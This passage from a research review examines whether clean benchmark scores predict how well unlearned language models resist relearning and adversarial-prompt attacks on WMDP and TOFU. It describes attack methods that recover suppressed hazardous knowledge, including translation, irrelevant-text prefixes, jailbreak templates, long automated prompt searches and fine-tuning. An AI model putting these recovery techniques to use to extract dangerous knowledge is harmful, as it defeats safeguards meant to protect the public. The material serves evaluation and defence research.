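In the Korean experiment, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, which targeted multiplication and division, α had to reach about 0.55 before relearning slowed meaningfully. At α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The strongest setting matched the filtered model's robustness using 60 to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

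Because every repair has the same 95% target, models with very different resistance can end up with similar utility. MaxEnt had already lowered addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%, and 95% of that is 75.5%, so a repaired model may still be 12 points below the original. But this loss no longer indicates how robust the model is, because the developer gained robustness through additional training steps.

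Without enough compute for the repair, the model loses general ability. Lee and colleagues tried several values of α on Gemma-2-2B and measured MMLU after retraining. The original model scored 55%, and the retrained models scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25%, the level of guessing, at 0.6. The repair used 300 million tokens, against 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. If Gemma needed the same share of pretraining as the Korean experiment did at α = 0.6, which was 35%, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. It is therefore untested whether a large developer would get the smooth trade-off of the small experiments, although Lee and colleagues expect that it would.

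### What a utility loss indicates

A loss of general ability is evidence of removal only if repairing the model restores that ability while accuracy on the target knowledge stays at the level of a never-exposed model, even under a serious relearning attack. Any loss that remains should be mainly in neighbouring subjects. None of the models above that lost much of their general ability has met all of these conditions. When general ability and target knowledge return together, as they did in the GradDiff model fine-tuned on maths, the loss was a sign of damage rather than removal.

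The loss of general ability often depends on where the researchers stopped training or how much of the damage they could repair. An MMLU score is then a poor guide to resistance, as the biology results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* show. NPO and RMU with SAM both scored 51.9% on MMLU, a loss of 13 points, but after relearning NPO reached 66.7% accuracy on the held-out questions and RMU with SAM reached 49.0%. MLP breaking with CIR and SAM lost only 0.2 points on MMLU and reached 31.4% after relearning. There are so few held-out questions that the gap between NPO and RMU with SAM amounts to about five answers, but the gap between NPO and MLP breaking is about ten.

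## Clean scores and recovery under changed or adversarial prompts

Clean scores should predict recovery under prompting attacks better than under any other kind of attack, because neither clean tests nor prompting attacks change the model's internals.

### Early tests with altered questions

Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) applied RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, separately to two small open models until each got fewer than 20% of the target questions right. They then reworded or translated the questions, or added solved examples from other subjects, and kept the best result. The LLMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 3.0% to 37.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The largest relative increase, 1,750%, was from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity, still below the score expected from guessing.

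Scores this far below 25% are possible because a missing answer counted as wrong. When the LLMU model answered a biology question, it was right 59.4% of the time, so it must have answered only about 5% of them (3.0/59.4). After translation, it answered about 77% and got 48.6% of those right. The clean score therefore mostly measured how often the model gave a usable answer. Clean scores were also a poor guide to which method would score higher after rewording. The method with the lower clean accuracy did better in five of six comparisons across two models and three sets of questions, although two of those reversals were two points or less.

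Utility scores can be just as fragile. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in WMDP's forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the changed questions, but the RMU version's accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance, although its ordinary MMLU score was close to the original model's. On TOFU, they put a question about a forgotten author and a question about a retained one into the same prompt. A model trained to refuse tended to refuse both. A model unlearned with gradient ascent had done worse when asked only about retained authors, but combining the questions hardly affected it.

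### Forget Quality against eight kinds of attack

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of adversarial prompts with Forget Quality, the TOFU benchmark's measure of how closely an unlearned model matches one that never saw the data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's data about invented authors, then applied four unlearning methods, including AltPO, which rewards plausible alternative answers. A second language model wrote eight kinds of prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

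| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

The "unprotected base model", presumably the copy fine-tuned on all the authors, reached 87.5%. The paper's abstract reports Forget Quality above 0.91 alongside attack success of 72.8 to 84.3%, but the 84.3% belongs to RMU, whose Forget Quality was only 0.765. For the three methods with Forget Quality above 0.91, attack success ranged from 72.8 to 75.3%.

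The method with the worst Forget Quality leaked the most, and the correlation between Forget Quality and leakage across the four models is −0.88. But this is not significant at the 5% level, which for four models requires a correlation beyond −0.95. The correlation also depends on RMU.

The experiment was also small, because Gupta and colleagues attacked only the models that had unlearned TOFU's 1% split, which has 40 questions about two authors. A Forget Quality of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of 5/40 between the two cumulative distributions, and RMU's lower score of 0.765 corresponds to 6/40, a difference of one question. The gap would have to reach 13/40 for the statistical test to detect a difference at the 5% level. A high Forget Quality on this split is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles one never trained on the two authors. The attack results are similarly coarse,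 with NPO, SimNPO and AltPO differing by at most 8 responses out of 320.

### What counts as a leak

The 0.2 threshold is low. In *REBEL*, an earlier study whose attack method Gupta and colleagues adapted, the judge classed responses scoring around 0.80 as not leaked. To check their own judge, Gupta and colleagues had one person read ten responses without seeing the scores. The person agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. One of these gave an author's parents the wrong occupations and scored 0.739, more than some correct disclosures. The third response revealed the fact but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. No threshold applied to the ten published scores would have matched the person's decisions more than eight times.

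The researchers chose the ten cases to cover every method and attack, so the seven-out-of-ten result doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy. Still, all three audited RMU responses scored between 0.189 and 0.214, and none was a clear disclosure. If these responses are typical, a slightly different threshold could change RMU's 84.3% considerably.

Gupta and colleagues also report that the judge's scores correlate at 0.924 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. This correlation is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. TOFU's answers repeat much of the question, so a wrong answer in the right sentence form can score highly on both measures.

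The attack success rate of a model never trained on the two authors would show how much this matters. Forget Quality requires such a model, but Gupta and colleagues don't report its attack success rate. *BLADE* provides a partial substitute. On the same split, a version of the same 3-billion-parameter model that was not trained on the two authors had an average clean ROUGE-L score of 0.409. Given how closely the judge follows ROUGE-L, it would probably pass the 0.2 threshold fairly often.

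If c is its unknown attack success rate, the share of recoverable knowledge left after NPO would be roughly:

(72.8 − c) / (87.5 − c)

This comes to 74% if c is 30, but only 16% if c is 70. Some of the facts can also be guessed. The paper's main example of a leak is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which Feng and colleagues had used to show how names in TOFU reveal answers.

Ordinary questions translated into seven languages produced far fewer leaks, in 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%), but this rate isn't comparable with the attack results because it uses a different criterion, a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. The rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the models answered in those languages and the references were in English, the zeros may only reflect the different scripts, which would leave few words to match. The four methods had identical rates in most languages, so the test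 could barely rank them.

### Where the rankings hold

*BLADE* provides the best evidence in favour of clean scores. It tested unlearned models on paraphrased and perturbed TOFU questions and reports that the rankings are consistent with its standard metrics. The agreement is partly built in, because the clean and adversarial scores are both harmonic means that include the same utility figure. However, the published numbers make it possible to take utility out. If H is the adversarial score, which averages four terms, and U is utility, the harmonic mean of the other three terms is:

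R = 3 / (4/H − 1/U)

After the same correction to the clean score, the rank correlation between clean forgetting and resistance across six methods is between about 0.8 and 1 in all six settings (two model sizes and three forget splits). This excludes gradient ascent, which destroyed the model in three of the settings.

SimNPO and BLADE are easy to rank, though. For the larger model on the 1% split, the SimNPO version still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 92%, while the BLADE version gave them a probability near zero. BLADE's models also sometimes answer forget-set questions with meaningless tokens, which lowers both the clean score and the leakage.

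In the same paper, clean scores track the success of stronger attacks less closely. On the 1-billion-parameter model, attack success with two fixed adversarial templates had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.96 with clean ROUGE-L, depending on the split and again excluding gradient ascent. The correlation was 0.47 to 0.82 for token strings that an automated search had optimised against each model. On the 5% split, SimNPO had by far the highest clean ROUGE-L (0.741, compared with 0.308 for NPO), but the search succeeded less often against SimNPO than against NPO (28% compared with 32%). Each of these success rates is based on only 25 questions, so some of the disagreement is noise.

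### A longer search for prompts

In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) searched much harder, trying up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model revealed the answer. The tests used 100 WMDP biology questions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TOFU's 10% split on a 1-billion-parameter model. IDK-DPO and IDK-NLL train a model to say "I don't know", and UNDIAL trains it to copy a version of its own predictions in which the words to be forgotten are less likely.

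| Method | WMDP, ordinary question | WMDP, after search | TOFU, ordinary question | TOFU, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 21 | 31 | 0.00 | 8.25 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 33 | 2.00 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 25 | 60 | 4.75 | 36.25 |
| UNDIAL | 26 | 85 | – | – |
| IDK-DPO | 28 | 69 | 0.00 | 22.00 |
| IDK-NLL | 32 | 93 | 0.50 | 22.00 |
| RMU | – | – | 0.25 | 16.50 |
| AltPO | – | – | 1.50 | 30.00 |

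Rybak and colleagues conclude that standard metrics do not reliably rank methods by how much an attacker can recover. This claim is too strong, because the rank correlation between clean and attacked scores is 0.94 on WMDP and 0.86 on TOFU. Their main example is that NPO and SimNPO have similar clean scores but very different leakage. That is a good argument that clean scores do not predict the amount of leakage, but clean accuracy on WMDP still puts the two methods in the right order.

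However, how well a clean score predicts leakage depends on which score is used. Rybak and colleagues report other measures for five of the TOFU methods. Across these five, ROUGE-L has a rank correlation of 0.87 with leakage after the search, while the average probability of the correct answer has a correlation of about −0.1. Much of this difference comes from IDK-NLL, which teaches the model to say "I don't know" without making the real answer unlikely. Under this method, the correct answer keeps an average probability of 55%, but the search recovered only 22% of the answers.

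The high leakage levels should be interpreted more cautiously than the rankings. The model that writes the prompts sees the correct answer, so some prompts may steer the target towards it. Rybak and colleagues report no attack results for a model that was never exposed to the knowledge. With thousands of attempts at a four-option question, a model might also pick the right letter by chance. GradDiff's low figure on WMDP could equally come from general damage to the model, as in the student project described earlier.

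### Why mild and strong attacks can disagree

Suppose each forgotten fact has a threshold, the strength of prompting needed before the model reveals it. Let L(s) be the share of facts that an attack of strength s releases. The clean score is then L(0), and for a mild rewording:

L(s) ≈ L(0) + s × L′(0)

When s is small, the first term dominates, and methods keep their ranking unless their clean scores were close. A long search also recovers facts with high thresholds. The number of these facts depends on what knowledge remains in the weights and how strongly the method suppressed it, and L(0) provides little information about either.

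In Rybak and colleagues' TOFU results, two such curves cross. Under ordinary questions, NPO leaked more than SimNPO (4.75% against 2%). With ten sampled answers per question, SimNPO leaked more (18.5% against 7.25%), and the full search widened the difference.

A rewording that looks harmless to a person can be a strong attack on a particular model. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with several rewordings of WMDP's biology questions. The RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr-7B both averaged about 30% accuracy. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised the ELM version to 57.3%, close to the original model's 66.5%, and no other method showed a comparable gain. ELM also gained the most from prompting attacks in Che and colleagues' comparison.

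RMU's average had a different cause. Only 40% of its responses were in a valid format. Those responses were about 40% accurate, and Jang and colleagues gave every invalid response the 25% expected from guessing. They argue that answer format better explains many earlier reports of knowledge recovered through prompts. Doshi and Stickland's results partly fit this explanation. Their largest gain came with a jump in the number of questions answered, but the accuracy of those answers was well above guessing.

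### The prediction that survives

Clean scores do not predict the level of leakage under adversarial prompts. Adding a fixed number of points to the clean score to account for the attack doesn't help either, because the gains in Rybak and colleagues' WMDP results range from 10 to 61 points. None of these studies compared forecasts fitted with and without clean scores, so we don't know whether clean scores would improve a forecast based on other measurements.

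Clean scores still roughly rank unlearning methods by how much knowledge an attack recovers, and they do so best when the methods differ widely in how much they visibly forget and the prompts are only mildly reworded. Even under the long search, clean accuracy clearly above guessing was a useful warning that knowledge could be recovered. In a separate clean measurement by Rybak and colleagues, UNDIAL, IDK-NLL and IDK-DPO scored between 33% and 35% on WMDP biology, and the search later succeeded on 69 to 93% of questions. NPO, GradDiff and SimNPO scored between 25% and 27%, close to guessing, and the search succeeded on 31 to 60%. Clean scores did not explain most of the difference in recovery among these last three methods.

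## Tests of the evaluation scores themselves on pools of models with known training

Clean scores can conflict for the same model. In Rybak and colleagues' experiments, ordering unlearning methods by ROUGE-L roughly matched their order by how much knowledge an attack later recovered, but ordering them by the average probability of the correct answer did not. To find out which scores are reliable, Dorna and colleagues tested them on models whose training data the researchers controlled.

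### Sixty models with known training

The test used 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B, each fine-tuned on a version of TOFU. The training data for 30 of them, the positive pool, included the facts about the 20 invented authors in the 10% forget split, while the data for the other 30, the negative pool, left those facts out. Each pool has one model for every combination of three versions of the training data, five learning rates and two stopping points.

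The positive models were trained on the facts as original answers, paraphrased answers or long biographies. The negative pool contains matching decoys, some trained on the forget-set questions with wrong answers and others on biographies of celebrities. A metric that only detects the style of the training data should therefore fail to separate the pools.

Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the models that learned the facts. They measure this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC-ROC), which comes from comparing every positive model with every negative one:

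faithfulness = (pairs in which the positive model scores higher + half of the ties) / (30 × 30)

A useless metric gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The twelve metrics in the original test ranged from 0.71 to 0.95.

No model in either pool went through unlearning. The positive models answer openly, so a high faithfulness value doesn't show that a metric can find suppressed knowledge. A second set of tests examines that question on unlearned models.

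### Stability under relearning and quantisation

The relearning test trains each unlearned model for one pass on the whole forget set, answers included. To account for new learning, Dorna and colleagues divide the never-exposed model's gain by the unlearned model's, as described earlier, and cap the ratio at 1. The quantisation test stores the weights in 4 bits and divides the score before quantisation by the score after it, again capped at 1.

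These formulas penalise a metric only when its score rises too much. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, quantisation can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score, and the one-sided formula treats that fall as perfect stability. They propose symmetric versions:

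R = 1 − |Δu − Δn| / (|Δu| + |Δn|)

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

R is stability under relearning, where Δu is the change in the unlearned model's score and Δn is the change in the never-exposed model's. Q is stability under quantisation, where m and m′ are the scores before and after.

If relearning raises a metric by 0.60 in the unlearned model and by 0.20 in the never-exposed model, then R = 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. The older formula gives 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. Whenever both scores rise and the unlearned model's rises more, R = 2r/(1 + r), where r is the older ratio. If the two scores move in opposite directions, R is zero.

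R reflects only the relative size of the two changes. A rise of 0.06 in the unlearned model and 0.02 in the never-exposed one also gives 0.5, although so small a recovery might not matter. A rise of 0.20 in the unlearned model and 0.60 in the never-exposed one gives 0.5 too, even though the unlearned model relearned more slowly than a model that never had the facts. Treating both directions alike makes sense for judging whether a metric is stable, but an auditor worried about recovery would only mind a larger rise in the unlearned model.

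### Twenty metrics on 150 unlearned models

Lee, Kim and Jo applied both tests to 20 metrics, again on TOFU's 10% split with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their 150 unlearned models came from eight methods (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, IDK-NLL, IDK-DPO, AltPO, RMU and UNDIAL), each with 18 or 24 combinations of settings. The table gives ten of the metrics, including the Unlearning Depth Score, which they introduced.

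| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Stability, quantisation | Stability, relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How much of an answer the model completes exactly after seeing its beginning | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 |
| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of reworded correct answers | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 |
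| Truth Ratio | Probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE | Share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's own answer | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Min-K | Whether an answer's least likely tokens suggest that the model trained on it | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 |
| CKA | How closely the pattern of activations resembles the never-exposed model's | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |
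| Fisher | How sensitive the weights are to the forget set | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| Logit Lens | What the original model's output layer can read from each layer's activations | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | How much the original model's confidence falls when it receives the unlearned model's activations | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |

Extraction Strength is 1 − k/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the number of those tokens the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Truth Ratio here is p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong)], so a higher value means more knowledge, unlike the ratio used in Forget Quality.

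Truth Ratio is the most faithful of the metrics that use only a model's outputs, but it is among the least stable under relearning. If every unlearned model gained more than the never-exposed model, and by the same factor, Truth Ratio's R of 0.234 would correspond to gains about 7.5 times as large as the never-exposed model's. For Extraction Strength, the figure would be 1.6 times. Truth Ratio evidently distinguishes models that openly know the facts from models that never learned them, but a low value after unlearning is weak evidence of how much knowledge one pass of training will restore.

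Stability under quantisation is much less informative. CKA has the highest quantisation stability in the table, although it hardly separates the two pools and has almost no stability under relearning.

The Unlearning Depth Score came first on faithfulness and on the combined result, but its inventors ran the comparison and also changed the stability formula. Its faithfulness lead over Truth Ratio amounts to about 22 of the 900 pairs of models, and the standard error of each value, calculated with a standard formula, is 0.02 to 0.03 even if all 60 models were independent. The score also uses the original model and the never-exposed model as reference points, and these closely resemble the models in the positive and negative pools. That resemblance can't fully explain the score's high faithfulness, because CKA and Fisher use the same references and separated the pools poorly. On relearning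 stability, the score came second to Fisher and was almost level with Paraphrased Probability, although both separated the pools much less well. A group with no metric of its own in the comparison should repeat the test.

Relearning stability also differs between the two studies. In Dorna and colleagues' test, it was 0.68 for Extraction Strength, 0.43 for Truth Ratio and 0.48 for ROUGE. The new formula gives a higher value than the old one whenever the unlearned model gains more than the never-exposed model. All three values would therefore have risen if every unlearned model had done so, but Truth Ratio and ROUGE fell. Some unlearned models may have gained less than the never-exposed one, which only the new formula penalises, or the difference may come from the choice of models. Extraction Strength still had the best combined result of the output-based metrics in both studies.

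### Correlating scores before and after an attack

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) also favoured Extraction Strength in an earlier study, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. They used four methods and three sizes of forget set to unlearn TOFU's fictional authors from Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, which gave 24 combinations. For each of five metrics, they calculated the Pearson correlation across these combinations between the scores before and after an attack. The attacks were jailbreak prompts, decoding answers from the middle layers, relearning on the forget set, and replacing 5% of the tokens at random.

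Relearning affected the metrics most, while jailbreaks and random tokens generally had less effect. Extraction Strength kept the strongest linear relationship under relearning and decoding, and ROUGE did worst under relearning.

Wang and colleagues justify the method with a causal argument. They assume that an attack changes a model's superficial behaviour but not its underlying knowledge. If a metric depends mainly on knowledge, its scores before and after the attack should then fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. This reasoning suits jailbreak prompts but suits relearning less well, because training on the forget set adds knowledge. The study did not include a model that had never been exposed to that data, so it could not show how much. Wang and colleagues treat jailbreaks and decoding as the more important tests.

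Still, this comes closer than the stability formulas to testing whether a clean score predicts the score after an attack. A constant shift or a change of scale doesn't affect the correlation, so a metric can do well even if every score rises sharply. But even when the correlation is high, the prediction for a single model can be far off. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the prediction errors would be √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the standard deviation of the post-attack scores.

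The mix of models in the pool may also make the metrics look better than they are. The pool combines two language models that started with different Extraction Strengths, about 0.60 for Phi-1.5 and 0.80 for Llama-2-7B on the smallest forget set. It also includes models that scored near zero on both forget and retain data because plain gradient ascent had ruined them. As in the comparisons across methods, such differences can inflate a correlation.

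To account for the ruined models when comparing unlearning methods, Wang and colleagues blended each unlearned model's weights with the original's until the mixture kept most of its Extraction Strength on retained data (the target was 90% for Llama-2-7B). On the 5% split, the original Llama model scored 0.774 on the forget set. The gradient ascent model returned to 0.703 after blending, so nearly all of its apparent forgetting disappeared once its general behaviour came back. The NPO model reached only 0.110. Blending needs the original weights, so it isn't a practical attack, but it shows when a low forget score depends on general damage.

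### The same tests on models that read images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) extended the pool test to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. It tested thirteen metrics using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for removing private information about people.

The order changed considerably. BLEU, which counts short word sequences that two texts share, had the best combined result, with a faithfulness of 0.910 and a relearning stability of 0.988. ROUGE-L came second, at 0.870 and 0.964. Truth Ratio was third, and its relearning stability was 0.992, compared with 0.234 in Lee, Kim and Jo's test on TOFU. A metric's stability evidently depends on the models, the data and the attack, so a value measured on one benchmark can't be assumed to hold on another.

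Part of the reason may be that there was little to recover. Chen and colleagues combine several measures into a forgetting score, where higher means more forgetting. The model trained on the target facts scored 0.687 and the never-exposed model 0.696. The pools differ on some individual metrics, and a statistical comparison with the never-exposed model, similar to Forget Quality, separated them almost perfectly, at 0.991. But if the trained model answers hardly better than one that never saw the facts, relearning can recover little hidden knowledge, and most metrics will look stable.

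Classification accuracy, the closest of the thirteen metrics to the multiple-choice accuracy used on WMDP, had a faithfulness of only 0.604, so it was not much better than chance at telling which models had learned the facts. Its relearning stability was 0.930. The low faithfulness is a poor result for the most common type of clean forget score, but it comes from a single benchmark where the exposed models seem to have learned little.

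### Forgetting more than a model that never knew

A model that never trained on the facts to be forgotten also provides a target for the forget score. Dorna and colleagues combined four metrics, including Extraction Strength and Truth Ratio, into a forgetting score from 0 to 1. The model that never saw the facts scored only 0.31, because a model can partly guess TOFU's answers or match their wording without knowing the facts. A model unlearned with GradDiff scored 0.97, well above that target.

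When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by forgetting and utility alone, GradDiff came first. When they added a privacy score, GradDiff fell to last place, with a combined score of about 0.01. The privacy score measures whether someone could tell from a model's confidence that it had trained on the forget set, and how closely that result matches the result for the model never exposed to the set.

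They had chosen each method's settings by forgetting and utility, the two clean scores. Lee, Kim and Jo also included privacy, and their best GradDiff model reached a combined score of 0.69 on the same forget split. The comparison is rough because the studies searched different settings. The privacy score also doesn't measure recovery under attack. But the results suggest that tuning by clean scores can select a version that has gone far past the behaviour of a model without the knowledge, when the same method could have produced a closer match.

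Other researchers are trying to correct the forget score itself. In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence only on the core tokens of an answer and use a separate validation set to correct for bias. Like the Unlearning Depth Score, this metric has been tested mainly by the researchers who proposed it.

### From a stable metric to a forecast

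Lee, Kim and Jo argue that the Unlearning Depth Score is so stable that its value before an attack strongly predicts robust erasure, so practitioners could skip testing after the attack. Their stability results don't establish this, because R compares a metric with itself, and predicting recovery requires relating a score from before the attack to the knowledge an attacker obtains afterwards.

They say the result arises because one pass of relearning quickly restores a model's ability to write the answers, which makes ROUGE unstable. The Unlearning Depth Score stays stable because the same pass barely changes the deeper knowledge it measures. An attacker wants the written answers. A metric that stays stable while those answers return may describe the inside of the model accurately, but its stability alone doesn't show how many answers will return.

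A metric that gave every model the same value would be perfectly stable, which is why Dorna and colleagues combine stability with faithfulness. But they measure faithfulness on models that never went through unlearning, so a metric that does well on both tests may still fail to distinguish an unlearned model that will recover 30% of the facts from one that will recover 80%.

The published averages also hide differences between models. Extraction Strength's average R of 0.770 could mean that every unlearned model gained 1.6 times as much as the never-exposed one, or that 70% of the models matched the never-exposed model exactly and the rest gained more than seven times as much. Someone releasing a single model would want to know which group it belonged to, and the average doesn't show this.

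A direct test would be to forecast post-attack accuracy from Extraction Strength and utility, then check whether adding the Unlearning Depth Score improves the forecast. Lee, Kim and Jo have published results for all 150 models on all 20 metrics, which may be enough to try this on TOFU.

The alternative is to run the attack and report the result. Dorna and colleagues recommend this for a final audit before release, but not for routine use during development, because it takes extra computing and requires access to the weights. (They also tried decoding answers from a middle layer, but almost every metric scored close to 1, so they left that test out of the ranking.)

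### What the filters leave out

Both TOFU studies calculate stability only for models that pass two filters. A model must keep at least 80% of the original model's utility, and its score on the metric under test must fall on the "unlearned" side of the threshold that best separates the positive pool from the negative pool.

The utility filter is reasonable for someone choosing a model to deploy, but it removes the models whose low forget scores are most likely to reflect damage. When Dorna and colleagues dropped the filter, the metrics became less stable under quantisation. In Chen and colleagues' ranking of ten methods, which had no such filter, gradient ascent had the highest robustness, at 0.881, but its utility was 0.066, compared with 0.421 for the original model. They suspect that the unlearned model had partly lost its ability to answer anything.

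The second filter means that each metric is tested on a different set of models. A model may count as unlearned under one metric but not another, so part of the difference between the metrics' stability values could come from differences in the models tested. A fairer comparison would also report each metric's stability on the models that count as unlearned under every metric.

This filter also removes every model that still retains the facts according to the metric being tested. The stability test can therefore reveal when a model passes a metric but then relearns quickly, but it can't reveal false alarms. It also can't show how well a high forget score predicts later recovery, which is the use in which clean scores did best under adversarial prompts.

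Neither TOFU study tests WMDP and MMLU accuracy, the two scores that developers of hazardous-knowledge unlearning usually report. Testing them would require a pool of models pretrained with and without dual-use biology data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models could be the start of such a pool, but their WMDP biology scores differed by only about 13 points, so even a faithful metric would have a fairly narrow gap to detect.

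## Theories of why suppressed knowledge returns quickly

A clean benchmark tests a model's outputs on a limited set of questions, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Models with some of those settings need far less training than others to recover the knowledge.

A toy model with two weights illustrates how suppressed knowledge can return quickly. Its confidence in a forgotten answer is g × k, where k is the strength of the stored fact and g is a gate on it. In one version, k = 1 and g = 0, so the fact is intact but the gate is shut. In the other, both weights are 0.01. The outputs are 0 and 0.0001, which are practically the same. An attacker then trains both versions towards an output of 1, using squared error. The gradient for g is proportional to k, so the gate in the first version starts to open immediately. The second version has to build up both weights from 0.01,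 and takes nearly eight times as long to reach an output of 0.5.

The clearest real case is the two students that Lee and colleagues trained, whose outputs nearly matched but which relearned at very different speeds. There also seem to be many equivalent weight settings. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports connected regions of weight space in which models all do well at unlearning, although models in one region can still differ in other ways. An edit may not even move the weights away from the secret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, one step of training restored the secret after an edit to the value matrix, while the unedited model needed two.

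This argument explains how clean scores can fail, but it doesn't identify which models will relearn quickly.

### Dominant and minor directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the paper that introduced MCU, tries to identify them from activations. The researchers studied activations in Llama-3.1-8B that each have 4,096 dimensions. They ranked the principal components of these activations by variance, s, which measures how far the activations for forget-set text spread along each component. The variance is large for the few dominant components and small for the many minor ones.

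Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, hᵤ the same activation after unlearning and hᵣ after a relearning attack. For the direction vₖ, the researchers define:

change ratio = |⟨hᵤ − h₀, vₖ⟩| / Σ |⟨hᵤ − h₀, vⱼ⟩|, summed over all directions j

recovery ratio = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, vₖ⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − h₀, vₖ⟩

The change ratio is the share of unlearning's total change that falls along one direction. The recovery ratio is the share of that change that the relearning attack reversed. If unlearning moved an activation from 10 to 2 along some direction and relearning moved it back to 9, the recovery ratio is 7/8, or about 88%.

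These ratios are the basis for the pattern described earlier, in which unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions and relearning then reverses most of that change. The researchers first report this pattern for gradient ascent, and they also found it with NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, with LoRA training, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

### The two theorems in outline

The paper derives both parts of this pattern by treating training as linear, so that activations shift in proportion to weight changes. A training step on one forget-set text then shifts the activation on another text by −ηκg, where η is the learning rate, κ is a constant, and g is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the first text's activation.

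For a loss that pulls an activation h towards a target t, as RMU's does, g is roughly h − t, so the gradients vary most in the directions where the activations do. By the first theorem, after T steps on independently drawn texts, the average squared shift along a direction is proportional to s × T, plus a small noise term. The change ratio uses absolute shifts instead of squared ones, so it should scale with the square root of s. A direction with one hundredth of another's variance should therefore change about one tenth as much.

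The second theorem applies the same reasoning to relearning. Each attack step reverses a fixed fraction of the change that remains, and that fraction is proportional to s. After T steps:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c × s × T)

The constant c depends on the attacker's training settings. If c × s is 0.5 along a dominant direction, ten steps reverse 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%, of the change. Along a direction with one hundredth of the variance, c × s is 0.005, so ten steps reverse only about 5% of the change, a hundred steps about 39%, and a thousand about 99%.

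The formula alone therefore predicts a delay rather than erasure. The paper adds a second argument that minor directions should be hard to recover even in long attacks. Let ρ be the share of a direction's variance that texts on the same subject have in common. With B texts in a batch, the signal-to-noise ratio of the attacker's gradient is about √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)). For B = 16, this is 12 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.4 when ρ is 0.01. The paper concludes that no amount of training on related data can reliably rebuild the minor directions for held-out facts. That seems too strong, because noise also averages out across batches, and a hundred independent batches would raise the ratio from 0.4 to 4. The argument also doesn't cover facts that are in the attack data.

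### How well this theory fits the evidence

Treating κ as constant is a drastic simplification. It implies that a training step on a virology paper shifts the activations on a cake recipe as much as those on another virology paper, so unlearning could never be selective. The researchers use this assumption only to find how change and recovery scale with s. They expect the same scaling if κ varies mildly, as long as the weights move little.

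The second theorem also assumes that the attack data share the forget set's dominant directions. This assumption fits *Beyond Forgetting*, where data from one WMDP domain restored knowledge of the other but unrelated data did not. It also fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that sentence form matters more than topic, if the dominant directions partly encode form. The student project's result with maths fine-tuning is harder to explain, because maths problems would have to share dominant directions with biology.

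The best support for this theory is the ablation described earlier, in which removing the dominant directions from the forget loss lowered recovery but removing middle or random directions did not. The attack designed against MCU also had the effect the theory predicts. It raised a gradient ascent model's cybersecurity score to 58.6%, a point above the original model's, but barely changed the MCU model's score.

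Other results in the same paper fit the theory poorly. Without CIR, adding MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by less than four points on either WMDP subject. On Years, the drop was larger for RMU (from 64.3% to 54.9%) but again small for MLP breaking (from 51.5% to 49.5%). CIR without MCU helped MLP breaking far more, and the change ratio can't explain that improvement because the changes to activations were still concentrated in the dominant directions.

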